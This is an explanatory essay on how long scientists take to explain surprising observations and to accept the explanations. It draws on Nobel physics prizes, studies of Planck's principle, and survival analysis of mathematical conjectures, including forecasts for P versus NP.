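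The stricter standard would lengthen other waits. The 2011 prize, which Schindler also counts as observation-first, rewarded the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Physicists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, but they do not know what dark energy is. Their description fits the observations, much as the London theory of 1935 described superconductors, but many would say the explanation is still missing.

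Explaining behaviour is the more relevant standard for puzzles about neural networks, because engineers already know what a network is made of and want to know why it behaves as it does. The quickest cases in Schindler's set may therefore be poor guides when they involved only identifying a new particle or planet.

### The puzzles without a prize

Schindler found only one discovery that won the prize before physicists had a correct account of it. He takes this as evidence that the committee implicitly shares Kuhn's view that a discovery is incomplete without an explanation. Whatever the committee's reasons, this pattern biases the explanation lags downward, because a phenomenon that nobody can explain is unlikely to be on the list.

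The solar neutrino puzzle illustrates the problem. Raymond Davis, who led the Homestake experiment, and Masatoshi Koshiba, who led a later one, received their prize in 2002, a year after experiments confirmed the explanation. If confirmation had taken another 30 years, the puzzle would probably be missing from Schindler's data, although it would have been just as important and its wait longer.

The committee sometimes awards a prize before the explanation is confirmed. Cronin and Fitch won in 1980 for discovering CP violation. The explanation predicted two quarks, which experimenters found in 1977 and 1995, and they did not fully confirm it until 2001. Schindler can show that a correct explanation existed at the time of the prize, but he cannot tell from its date alone whether the committee relied on it. The committee might have rewarded Cronin and Fitch without it.

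The Nobel committee can reward theorists after the observers have died, so the ban on posthumous prizes does not exclude observations that were explained only after a long wait. Schindler found four cases among the 19, including superconductivity, in which the observers had died before the theorists were rewarded. The sample mainly leaves out observations that are still unexplained.

Adding just a few long-unexplained puzzles would change the median. Ten of the 19 lags are a year or less, so the median is the longest of those ten. With two more such puzzles, the median would be the shortest of the lags over a year. Adding 21 instead would mean that only a quarter of the cases were explained within a year. We can't tell from the prizes how large the bias is without a count of equally important phenomena that remain unexplained.

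### High-temperature superconductivity as an open case

Schindler found one exception, high-temperature superconductivity. After Bednorz and Müller discovered it in 1986, Philip Anderson proposed resonating valence bond theory to explain it, but Schindler says many physicists now doubt that explanation. He suggests that Anderson's proposal may have swayed the Nobel committee in 1987, or that the committee required less explanation because physicists could already explain ordinary superconductivity.

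If Schindler used Anderson's proposal as the explanation, he presumably recorded a lag of no more than a year, which would make this one of the ten quick cases. If we instead treat the puzzle as open since 1986, the wait is at least 40 years as of 2026. The table shows how this choice affects the whole set.

| Measure | Explained by 1987 | Still open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an explanation within a year | 10 of 19 | 9 of 19 |
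| Total years of waiting | About 249 | At least 288 |
| Mean lag | 13.1 years | At least 15.2 years |
| Median lag | 1 year | Between 1 and 9 years |

The new median is the shortest of the nine slow waits. It is at most nine years, because one of those waits, for the explanation of CP violation, lasted nine years. The new mean is a lower bound, because the wait in this case hasn't ended.

The article does not give the date Schindler assigned to this explanation. If he left the case out of the lag calculation, adding it as unexplained would keep the median at one year and raise the mean to at least 14.5 years. Either way, the mean rises by a year or two, and about half of the surprises are still explained within a year.

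Counting the accelerating universe as unexplained too would probably reduce the quick explanations to eight of 19. Astronomers announced that discovery in 1998, so its wait would be at least 28 years. Both changes come from applying a stricter standard of explanation to the same data.

### Nineteen cases from one science

Ten of the 19 cases (53%) were explained quickly, but even if the 19 were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 32% to 73%. The mean wait is also sensitive to single cases. Superconductivity alone accounts for almost a fifth of the total waiting time, and without it the mean falls to 11.3 years.

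The sample is not random. Schindler acknowledges that he studied only physics and only discoveries prominent enough to win a Nobel Prize. Selecting for prominence could bias the lags in either direction. A striking anomaly attracts talented theorists, who may explain it sooner, but a prize committee may also favor a puzzle that went unsolved for decades before someone explained it.

Kuhn's examples from before 1972 also vary widely. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing unexpectedly in November 1895 and took seven weeks to establish that a new kind of ray was responsible. Nuclear fission took longer to recognise. Researchers bombarded uranium and studied the reaction for almost five years before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that its products looked like barium and other much lighter elements. Most researchers had been using chemical tests for heavy elements because they expected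 to find those.

Physics also had well-developed theories that could explain some surprises as soon as they appeared. Experimenters who found scaling could consult Bjorken, and Penzias and Wilson's radiation fitted a theory about 20 years old. In a science with fewer such theories, a smaller share of surprises would probably be explained within a year, and the median wait for an explanation could be closer to the waits in the slow half of Schindler's cases.

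## How long scientists take to accept an explanation

An explanation is of little use to a field until its members believe it. The acceptance lag ends when most of them do, which may be long before a prize. In Schindler's observation-first cases, the median wait from explanation to Nobel Prize was 15.5 years. Acceptance is harder to date than a publication or a prize because scientists change their minds at different times, often in private, and sometimes only partly.

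### A planet and a particle

Astronomers took years to accept the planet that Mayor and Queloz reported in 1995, the first found around a star like the Sun. In his Nobel lecture, which Schindler quotes, Queloz recalled "a wave of skepticism". Accepting the planet meant revising the theory of planet formation, and Queloz said physicists rarely change a well-established theory because of one unusual result.

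Martin Perl's group reported the tau lepton, a heavier relative of the electron, in 1975. In his lecture, Perl describes "several years of confusion and uncertainty" about the data and their interpretation. Theory did not require a charged lepton besides the electron and the muon, and the group had to rule out other explanations of its results.

"Several years" is too vague for a data set, and discoverers who turned out to be right may remember more opposition than they met. The doubters also had some reason for caution, since some surprising announcements, such as cold fusion, are never confirmed. Part of the acceptance lag is time that scientists should spend checking a claim.

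### Stand-ins for acceptance

Historians have to infer when scientists accepted an explanation. Surveys are the most direct evidence, because they record what scientists believe and can include people who never publish on the subject. But surveys can date a change of opinion only if someone conducts them both before and after it, and few people think of surveying a field until the dispute is already famous.

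Textbooks are easier to find. A textbook author who presents an explanation as settled believes that most colleagues accept it. But new editions take years to appear, so textbooks tend to make acceptance look later than it was. Citations are available for every year, but both critics and supporters cite a theory, and a citation awakening shows only that researchers have started paying attention.

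For older disputes, a historian can read letters, reviews and articles and record the year each scientist first declared support for an explanation. This method leaves out scientists who kept quiet, and a public statement may come long after a private change of mind. The historian also has to decide what counts as support, because many Victorian naturalists accepted that species evolve but doubted that natural selection was the main cause.

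How long geologists took to accept continental drift depends more on the starting date than on the choice of stand-in for acceptance. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century. *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology* says they changed sides "almost literally overnight" in the mid-1960s, and the physicist James Trefil writes that the change took less than five years once data from the ocean floor and elsewhere came in.

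The acceptance lag is more than 50 years if it is measured from Wegener's proposal. But Trefil points out that geologists accepted plate tectonics, a different theory. Wegener's version contained some false claims and had no mechanism for moving continents. If it was not substantially correct, most of those decades count as explanation lag, and the acceptance lag is under five years. The sum of the two lags is about the same either way, so it may be safer for comparing disputes than either lag alone.

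How long acceptance takes also varies by region. According to *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, published by NCSE, an American group that supports science teaching, American geologists were the most hostile to continental drift, and few of them had research interests in the Southern Hemisphere. Almost all of Wegener's early supporters came from that hemisphere. A survey in the 1930s would probably have found far more support in South Africa than in the United States.

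### Curves of adoption

The times at which scientists declare support for an explanation give a distribution of lags. Suppose 100 scientists are working on a subject when someone publishes an explanation. Ten accept it within a year, 30 within three years, 50 within five and 80 within ten, and the other 20 never do. The median lag is five years. If "most researchers" means four in five, the field's acceptance lag is ten years. If it means nine in ten, the field never accepts the explanation.

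If one of the 20 holdouts is still working when the records end, that scientist's wait is right-censored, like that of an unsolved puzzle. But a holdout who dies unconvinced will never accept the explanation, so the historian can't treat that wait as still in progress.

A field can also come to accept an explanation without persuading its opponents. Suppose 40 of the 100 scientists in a field accept it within five years and nobody changes their mind after that. Two holdouts then retire each year, and newcomers who learned the explanation as students and accept it replace them. If such newcomers also replace any supporters who retire, half the field accepts the explanation by year 10 and 70% by year 20, although 60 of the original 100 scientists never do.

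Each of these curves describes people within one dispute. The scientists read the same evidence and influence one another, so 100 personal lags are far from 100 independent cases. Adding another thousand people would make the curve smoother but would do little to help predict how long the next explanation will take to be accepted. Estimating a base rate for explanations requires one lag from each of many disputes.

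### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, thought that a new scientific truth usually triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it. This claim is now known as Planck's principle.

Taken literally, it implies that acceptance is slow. If careers last 40 years and scientists' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of a field retires each year. If nobody changes their mind and every newcomer accepts the new theory, half the field accepts the theory after 20 years and the whole field does after 40.

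Geologists moved much faster than that. Retirement would have replaced only 12.5% of them in five years. Even if the number of geologists had been doubling every ten years, newcomers would have made up at most about 38% of the field after five years. If Trefil's account is right, many working geologists must have changed their minds.

Most tests have examined a weaker claim, that older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this claim against the reception of Darwin's theory after 1859. The scientists who accepted the theory were 39.6 years old on average, and those who rejected it were 48.1. Yet Hull and his colleagues found that age was only a minor factor.

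The two findings are compatible. If ages within each group had a standard deviation of 12 years, about a quarter of the rejecters would have been younger than the average accepter, so a scientist's age would have been a poor predictor of his position. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, apparently summarizes the same study. But it says the researchers followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 8.5 years between the groups' average ages.

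Some opponents also had scientific reasons unrelated to their own age. According to *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, Darwin estimated that a single layer of rock had taken 250 million years to erode, while physicists thought the Earth itself was hardly that old. The physicists were wrong, but a scientist who trusted them in the 1860s was not simply being stubborn.

Peter Messeri reported in 1988 that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Established scientists may have had less to lose by supporting a disputed idea. Diamond had also found that age was a weak factor in whether economic historians accepted cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past.

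Younger scientists seem more willing to work with new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* uses the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 to identify new ideas and the papers that build on them. Younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas, especially when a young first author worked with an experienced last author. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that younger scientists are more likely to replace established ideas, while older ones get better at connecting work that nobody had linked before. But these studies measure what scientists choose to work on, and a researcher can accept a new explanation at once while continuing to work on something else.

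### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested Planck's idea using data on scientists' deaths. Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61.

The researchers took the papers that each of these stars published as last author, normally the head of the laboratory, in the final five years of life. A search algorithm then found articles on the same topic by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords, and each group of related articles counted as a subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

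The researchers gave each comparison subfield the same "death" year as its match. They then compared how activity changed after that year in the two groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the change that would have happened anyway as subfields aged. They left out the stars' own papers, so the loss of those papers could not affect the result.

The table gives the estimated effects of a star's death on publications and on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The percentages for grants are calculated from the study's coefficients.

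| Researchers in the subfield | Change in publications | Change in NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| The star's former co-authors | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |
| All | +5.2% | +4.7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 8.6% increase runs from about 3% to 15%. The co-authors' decline offset much of the growth, so the overall increase could be zero. Both changes grew over time, and neither group of subfields was growing faster than the other before the deaths.

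Most of the new work came from scientists who had worked in other fields. They drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to block outsiders. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough to discourage outsiders. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

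This supports part of Planck's claim, since leading scientists apparently do affect who works in a field and its direction. But it doesn't show that anyone resisted a correct explanation, because the study measured papers and grants rather than beliefs. An 8.6% rise in publications also can't be converted into years of delay. The researchers warn against applying their results to fields organised very differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are enormous.

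The results still seem to disagree with the studies of Darwin and plate tectonics. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They suggest that scientists lose too much by resisting or ignoring such theories. In ordinary research, the evidence is seldom strong enough to compel agreement, so a leading scientist's preferences can matter for longer. This is plausible, but the studies also measured different things. A geologist could have accepted plate tectonics immediately and still have discouraged outsiders from entering his own specialty.

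### Why scientists resist

In 1961, the sociologist Bernard Barber collected examples of scientists resisting discoveries. According to Mir and Ausloos, he attributed this resistance to conflict with the science of the day, professional specialisation and the discoverer's standing among scientists. In a partly quantitative study in 1970, Cole found that a paper's reception depended on its quality but also on its author's reputation. In 1972, Stent called a discovery premature if scientists could not connect it logically to what they already knew, and argued that this was why they had been slow to appreciate the discovery that DNA carries heredity.

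What could shorten the wait depends on why scientists resist. If the problem is an author's low standing, support from a prominent scientist could end it quickly. If a discovery is premature in Stent's sense, neither an endorsement nor an opponent's death will help much, because scientists still lack the knowledge to make sense of it. Continental drift looks more like a case of prematurity. Geologists resisted it for decades while it lacked a mechanism for moving the continents, then accepted it within a few years of the new data. Barber's examples can't show how common each cause is or how many years it usually adds.

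### One dispute or many

The tests of Planck's principle do not provide a base rate for how long scientists take to accept a theory. Hull's group and Messeri each followed people through a single dispute. Azoulay and colleagues studied thousands of subfields but did not date the acceptance of any theory. None of them fitted a distribution to how long acceptance took across many theories, so their results cannot show whether that distribution has a heavy tail.

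Collecting more case histories would help only if historians chose them systematically. *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* notes that a single case study could in principle refute a general claim about science but rarely does, because critics can object to its relevance or execution. A list of famous disputes also makes acceptance look slower than it is, because it omits explanations that everyone accepted within months. A list of theories that eventually won has the opposite bias, because it omits correct explanations that most scientists still reject.

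The wait from explanation to prize in Schindler's cases is a rough measure of how long acceptance takes, and it covers many discoveries. Its mean is close to its median, but this is weak evidence that very long waits are rare, because the prize can't be awarded posthumously. A theorist whose idea takes 70 years to be accepted will almost certainly have died by then.

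## Estimating waiting times when many problems are still unsolved

Schindler's physics prizes leave out almost all unexplained puzzles. Mathematics provides a record that includes open problems, because we know roughly when a conjecture was stated and whether anyone has since proved or disproved it.

### Ten puzzles, five of them open

Suppose a historian has followed ten puzzles. Scientists explained five of them after 1, 1, 2, 4 and 11 years. The other five are still open after 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 years. The median wait for the explained puzzles is 2 years, but all five open puzzles have waited longer than that. If the historian counts the open puzzles as though they were explained today, the median for all ten is 4.5 years, which is still too short because those five are still waiting.

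The **Kaplan-Meier estimate**, a standard method for right-censored data, counts each open puzzle for as long as the historian has watched it, then removes it. Each time an explanation arrives, she works out what share of the puzzles under observation stayed open, and multiplies these shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every explanation time up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of puzzles still unexplained after t years. At each explanation time, d is the number of puzzles explained and n is the number that were still open and under observation just before.

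| Years since the puzzle appeared | Puzzles under observation | Explained | Share that stays open | Estimated share still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 39% |

Seven puzzles remain after year 2, but only six are under observation in year 4, because one open puzzle is just 3 years old. It counts as a survivor in years 1 and 2 but provides no information about year 4. The open puzzles aged 5 and 8 drop out before year 11 for the same reason. The curve first falls below one half in year 11, so the estimated median wait is 11 years, more than five times the median of the explained cases.

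That median depends on a single puzzle. If the one explained in year 11 were still open, the curve would level off at 58% and the historian would have no median. With that explanation included, the curve ends at 39%, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. She can't calculate the mean wait, because nobody knows how long the remaining 39% will wait. Counting only the first 20 years of every wait gives a mean of 10.8 years, so the full mean implied by the curve must be at least that.

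The method also assumes that when the historian stops tracking a puzzle is unrelated to how hard the puzzle is. This assumption would fail if newer puzzles were harder than older ones. It would also fail if she stopped tracking puzzles that researchers had given up on, because she would then drop hard cases early and the curve would fall too fast.

### Estimating a constant rate

A simpler method assumes that every open puzzle has the same chance of an explanation each year. The ten puzzles have waited 67 years in total, 19 for the explained ones and 48 for the open ones. Five explanations in 67 puzzle-years is a rate of about 0.075 a year. The average wait is the inverse, 13.4 years, and the median is 9.3 years.

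Five explanations are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.4% to 17% a year, which corresponds to an average wait of 6 to 41 years.

The constant rate also fits the invented data rather badly. It predicts that 74% of puzzles will still be open after four years and 22% after 20, but the Kaplan-Meier estimates are 58% and 39%. Four of the five explanations came in the 31 puzzle-years when puzzles were at most four years old, and one came in the 36 puzzle-years after that age. The rate therefore seems to fall from 13% a year to 3%, though the later figure again depends on one explanation.

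Assuming a constant rate lets us extend the forecast past year 20, where the Kaplan-Meier curve stops. Any forecast beyond the longest observed wait needs some assumption like this about the shape of the distribution.

### Conjectures as a record of failures

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used waiting times in mathematics to forecast when a famous problem, P versus NP, would be solved. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups.

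Arbesman and Courtland took 18 solved problems, plotted how long each had gone unsolved, and estimated a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. *New Scientist* published the forecast, and a reader objected on the magazine's website that the method looked only at problems that mathematicians had solved. Taking 2 years as the median in the invented set is the same mistake.

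Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to estimate how long conjectures take to resolve, using Wikipedia's list of about 160. They looked for the year someone first stated each conjecture and the year someone proved or disproved it, if anyone had. They could not date 16, which left 144 conjectures, with 60 solved and 84 still open in January 2012.

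Hisano and Sornette could not reject the simplest model of how long mathematical conjectures take to prove, an exponential distribution with a constant solution rate of 0.01 a year, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69. But they also wrote that there was too little data, and that mathematics had changed too much, to draw a meaningful conclusion. The title of the published version, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013), puts more weight on these difficulties.

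Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied the Kaplan-Meier method to a set of conjectures found on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The result closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. This implies an average wait of about 169 years, with 0.6% of the open conjectures solved each year.

Lists of solved conjectures give much shorter waits. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and deliberately leaves out those still open or proved wrong. By the dates in its table, half were proved within 33 years of being posed. The 117-year figure comes from a different list, so the open cases may not explain the whole difference, but it is in the expected direction.

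### How a growing supply of problems shortens the observed waits

Leaving out open problems distorts estimates of waiting times more when the number of new problems is growing. Hisano and Sornette found that the yearly number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population and presumably of the number of mathematicians. At that rate, the yearly number triples every 55 years.

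Suppose half of all conjectures take 10 years to solve and the other half take 60, so the true average wait is 35 years. The conjectures solved in 2000 were then stated in either 1990 or 1940. Mathematicians stated about 2.7 times as many conjectures in 1990 as in 1940, so about 73% of those solved in 2000 had waited 10 years. The average wait among the conjectures solved that year is therefore only 23 years, even though no conjecture has become easier to solve.

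Hisano and Sornette prove this for any distribution of waits. Let the number of conjectures stated in year t₁ be r₀e^(at₁), where a is the growth rate, and let f(τ) be the true distribution of waits, τ. A conjecture solved in year t₂ after a wait of τ years must date from year t₂ − τ. The number of such conjectures is therefore

r₀e^(a(t₂ − τ)) × f(τ) = r₀e^(at₂) × e^(−aτ) × f(τ)

The factor r₀e^(at₂) is the same for every wait that ends in year t₂. Adding up all the years of solution changes only the constant in front, provided the record is long compared with the waits, so the distribution among solved conjectures is

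P(τ) = C × e^(−aτ) × f(τ)

With growth of 2% a year, the factor e^(−aτ) reduces the number of 10-year waits by 18% and the number of 100-year waits by 86%. If the true waits are exponential with a rate of 0.01 per year, they average 100 years, but the waits of the solved conjectures are exponential with a rate of 0.03 per year and average 33 years.

The factor can also hide a heavy tail. Whatever the true distribution of waits, the distribution for solved conjectures eventually falls at least as fast as an exponential with a rate of 0.02. A historian who sees few very long waits among solved problems therefore can't conclude that very long waits are rare overall.

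Open conjectures help to correct this. If new conjectures have been growing at a steady rate for long enough, the solved ones must grow at that rate too. In one year, the solved pile gains a × (number solved), and these gains come from the open pile at a rate of λ × (number open). Setting the two equal gives

λ = a × (number solved) / (number open)

Hisano and Sornette removed all waits shorter than 20 years before fitting their model, which left 42 solved and 80 open conjectures. With these counts, the formula gives 0.02 × 42/80, or about 0.0105 a year, close to their fitted rate of 0.01. With the full list of 60 solved and 84 open conjectures, it gives 0.014 a year, or an average wait of 70 years, so removing the short waits lowers the estimated rate.

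The Kaplan-Meier method avoids the problem without a model of the supply, because it measures each conjecture's age from its own starting date and compares it only with others that have reached the same age. It still requires a complete list and a solution rate that doesn't change between eras.

Waits among solved problems are also a poor way to detect such a change. Kang and colleagues found no significant trend in the waits of conjectures proved since 1960, and took this as a sign that the pace of knowledge had stayed steady. But if every open conjecture suddenly became twice as likely to be solved each year, the number of solutions per year would double at once. Their average wait would not change at first, because they would come from the same pool of open problems. In the exponential model it would eventually fall, but only from 33 years to 25. Differences in difficulty could easily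 hide a change of that size in 61 cases whose waits range from 2 years to 387.

### What the lists leave out

A conjecture usually has to become well known before anyone adds it to Wikipedia. Hisano and Sornette thought their list was probably missing many conjectures that mathematicians solved within a few years or decades, because a problem tends to become famous when attempts to solve it fail or when it is important to mathematics.

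Only four of the 84 open conjectures were less than 20 years old. If the number of conjectures made per year grew by 2% a year, and 1% of open conjectures were solved each year, about 45% of the open ones should have been that young, or 38 of the 84. Most of the recent conjectures must have been missing from the list, unless mathematicians had almost stopped making them.

The remaining data do not fit the 100-year average perfectly either. After Hisano and Sornette removed the short waits, both the solved and open conjectures lay almost exactly on a curve that falls by 2% a year, apart from the four largest values. Their formula predicts a fall of 3% a year if the solution rate is 1%. The slower fall could mean that conjectures take longer than 100 years on average, or that the list still has too few medium waits relative to very long ones.

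Bergal mentions biases in both directions. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make waits look shorter than they are, or pay most attention to the conjectures that were hardest to solve, which would make waits look longer. The last hundred years of Bergal's survival curve contain few cases. The fit leaves out the final point, at 750 years, because the estimated share still open there is zero, which has no logarithm.

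The solution rate has probably changed as well. A critic in *New Scientist* argued in 2011 that Arbesman and Courtland's method required a stable process, but that the number of mathematicians had grown and their tools had improved. Hisano and Sornette's counts also suggest this, as the fitted number of solutions grew by 3.5% a year from 1850 to 2000, faster than the number of conjectures. Mathematicians may have become more productive, but solutions would also grow faster at first if the list began with recently posed problems that took time to solve.

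In 2026, OpenAI announced AI-generated proofs of several conjectures that had been open for decades, as Gasarch (2026) reports in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. This makes assuming a constant rate look even less safe.

### Two forecasts for P versus NP

Despite their reservations, Hisano and Sornette gave a best guess of a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They called the earlier estimate of 50% "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude.

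They say they combined the solution rate of 0.01 with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but the exponential distribution alone gives the same figure. The usual starting date for the problem is 1971, when Stephen Cook stated it precisely, and 1971 to 2024 is 53 years:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 41%

This is the chance that a new conjecture will be solved within 53 years. By 2012, P versus NP had already gone 41 years without a solution, so only the next 12 years mattered. At the same constant rate, the chance of a solution in those years was

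1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) = 11%

The 50% forecast may have the same flaw if Arbesman and Courtland also counted from 1971. An exponential curve that reaches 50% after 53 years gives a chance of about one in six for the 14 years from the end of 2010 to the end of 2024. Bergal's half-life of 117 years would have given a chance of 7% for the 12 years from 2012.

The starting date is also uncertain, but it matters less. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, notes that Kurt Gödel described the problem in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Counting from 1956 would have raised the 41% to 49%, but the chance for the years after 2012 would have stayed at 11% because a constant rate does not depend on the problem's age.

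Nobody solved the problem by 2024, and Fortnow's post describes it as still open in December 2026. This is only weak evidence against the forecasts of a 50% and a 41% chance of a solution. The chance of no solution was 50% under the first forecast, 59% under the second, and 89% under the corrected forecast of 11%. The outcome was therefore less than twice as likely under the corrected forecast as under the 50% one.

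A set of similar forecasts would be much more informative than one. If ten unrelated problems each had a 50% chance of being solved by 2024, the chance of all ten remaining open would be about 0.1%. If each had an 11% chance, it would be about 30%. The arithmetic shows the flaw in the 41% forecast, though, and that flaw would have been just as serious if someone had solved P versus NP in 2023.

Forecasters who know something about a problem can also make better estimates than they could from its age alone. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof for P versus NP in his lifetime, because he thinks mathematicians have no good approach to ruling out every possible fast algorithm. In late 2025, 21 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave September 2072 as the expected date for a solution. But their date for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was December 2059, and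 Fortnow was already writing of it as proved a year after that forecast.

### Four curves through the same data

Hisano and Sornette also fitted three other distributions, including a **lognormal distribution**, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. In their best fit, the logarithm had a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. This gives a median wait of e^4.2, or 67 years, which is almost the same as the exponential fit's median of 69 years. About two-thirds of waits fall between 20 and 221 years.

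The chance of a quick solution is very different. For a new conjecture, the exponential fit gives

1 − e^(−0.01 × 5) = 4.9%

within five years. In the lognormal fit, the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, which is 2.16 standard deviations below the mean of 4.2, and the chance of a value that low is about 1.5%.

The table also includes the other two distributions, the inverse Gaussian and the Burr type III. Its percentages and medians follow from the parameters that Hisano and Sornette report.

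| Fitted distribution | Solved within 5 years | Median wait in years | Still open after 100 years | Still open after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.9% | 69 | 37% | 0.7% |
| Lognormal | 1.5% | 67 | 37% | 4.7% |
| Inverse Gaussian | Almost 0 | 60 | 20% | 0.006% |
| Burr type III | 33% | 15 | 25% | 12% |

The exponential and lognormal curves are similar in the middle of the distribution but differ at both ends. After 500 years, about seven times as many conjectures are still open under the lognormal as under the exponential. These long waits raise the lognormal's average to 137 years, compared with 100 for the exponential. The Burr distribution has such a heavy tail that its average is infinite, even though its median is 15 years.

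Hisano and Sornette found that distributions with exponential-type tails seemed to fit slightly better, but the differences were not significant. They chose the exponential because it was the simplest. The estimated chance of a solution within five years could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to one in three, depending on the distribution chosen.

Part of the reason is that all four fits ignore waits of less than 20 years, so the five-year figures are extrapolations. The discarded cases provide a rough check. Mathematicians solved 18 of the 144 conjectures within 20 years, about 13%. The exponential predicts 18%, the lognormal 16%, the inverse Gaussian 3% and the Burr 55%. The exponential and lognormal are much closer to this share than the other two, but the true share could be well above 13% if the list is missing many quickly solved conjectures, as Hisano and Sornette believe.

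Short waiting times would be fairly easy to measure with better records. Researchers could write down about 240 conjectures as mathematicians state them and check after five years how many have been solved. A sample of that size would give about an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4.9% chance of being solved within five years from a 1.5% chance. The list would have to include obscure conjectures, chosen before anyone knew which would become famous.

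Long waiting times are much harder to estimate. The exponential fit predicts that if all 144 conjectures were 500 years old, about one would still be open, while the lognormal fit predicts about seven. Almost none of the conjectures are that old, since most date from after 1850, so the data can barely test these predictions. Collecting enough data would take centuries, and the solution rate would certainly change in that time.

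### What a problem's age implies

The shape of the distribution also determines what a forecaster should think about a problem that has already waited a long time. For an exponential, the chance that a problem open after t years stays open for another u years is

S(t + u) / S(t) = e^(−λ(t + u)) / e^(−λt) = e^(−λu)

The age t cancels out. At a rate of 0.01 per year, the expected further wait is 100 years, whether the conjecture was stated yesterday or 300 years ago.

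A **Pareto distribution** has a heavy tail in which the share still waiting falls as a power of time. If m is the shortest possible wait and α sets how fast the tail falls, then S(t) = (m/t)^α for waits longer than m. The chance of another u years is

S(t + u) / S(t) = (t / (t + u))^α

The expected further wait now depends on how long the problem has already been open. For a problem that has been open for t years, it is t/(α − 1) years if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With α = 2, the expected further wait is 10 years for a problem that has been open for 10 years, and 40 years for one that has been open for 40.

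The table gives the chance that a problem of a given age will be solved in the next five years. It uses the two fits to the conjecture data and, for illustration, an unfitted Pareto distribution with α = 1.

| Age of the open problem | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4.9% | 1.5% | – |
| 20 years | 4.9% | 5.8% | 20% |
| 55 years | 4.9% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| 100 years | 4.9% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
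| 500 years | 4.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

In the lognormal fit, very few problems are solved immediately, and the chance of a solution peaks after a few decades and then declines slowly. In the Pareto fit, the chance declines from the start. The three curves are fairly close for a 55-year-old problem, which P versus NP was in 2026. For a 20-year-old problem, however, the Pareto fit gives about four times the chance that the exponential fit does.

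Lipton reaches the same Pareto rule by adapting the controversial Doomsday Argument about how long humanity will last. If someone hears about a problem at a random moment in its life, there is a 75% chance that the moment falls before the last quarter of that life. A problem that has been open for t years will therefore last at least another t/3 years with 75% confidence. More generally, its chance of lasting at least another u years is t/(t + u), which is the Pareto formula with α = 1.

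He points out that this conflicts with a constant rate of 0.01 a year. A problem that has been open for 87 years has a 75% chance of lasting another 29 by the Doomsday rule, and slightly less at the constant rate. The two estimates differ more for older problems. The honeycomb conjecture, which says that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, was recorded by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At the constant rate, the chance of waiting more than 2,000 years is about one in 700 million.

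This one case rules out a constant rate for every conjecture over the past 2,000 years, but it doesn't establish the Pareto rule. Very few mathematicians were working for most of that time, so a low rate in antiquity and a higher one today could also explain the wait. The Doomsday rule assumes that people hear about a problem at a random moment, which they rarely do. Lipton learned of P versus NP within months of its appearance in 1971, so the rule would have made a wait of nearly 50 years extremely unlikely.

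The two ways of reasoning can both be partly right, because a mixture of easy and hard problems has a falling hazard rate even if each problem's rate is constant. Suppose half of all new problems have a 10% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 1% chance. The average chance is 5.5% for a new problem, 2.2% for one still open after 20 years, and 1.1% for one still open after 50 years, when 99% of the remaining problems are hard ones. If the rates instead follow a gamma distribution, the waiting times for the whole set have exactly a Pareto-type tail.

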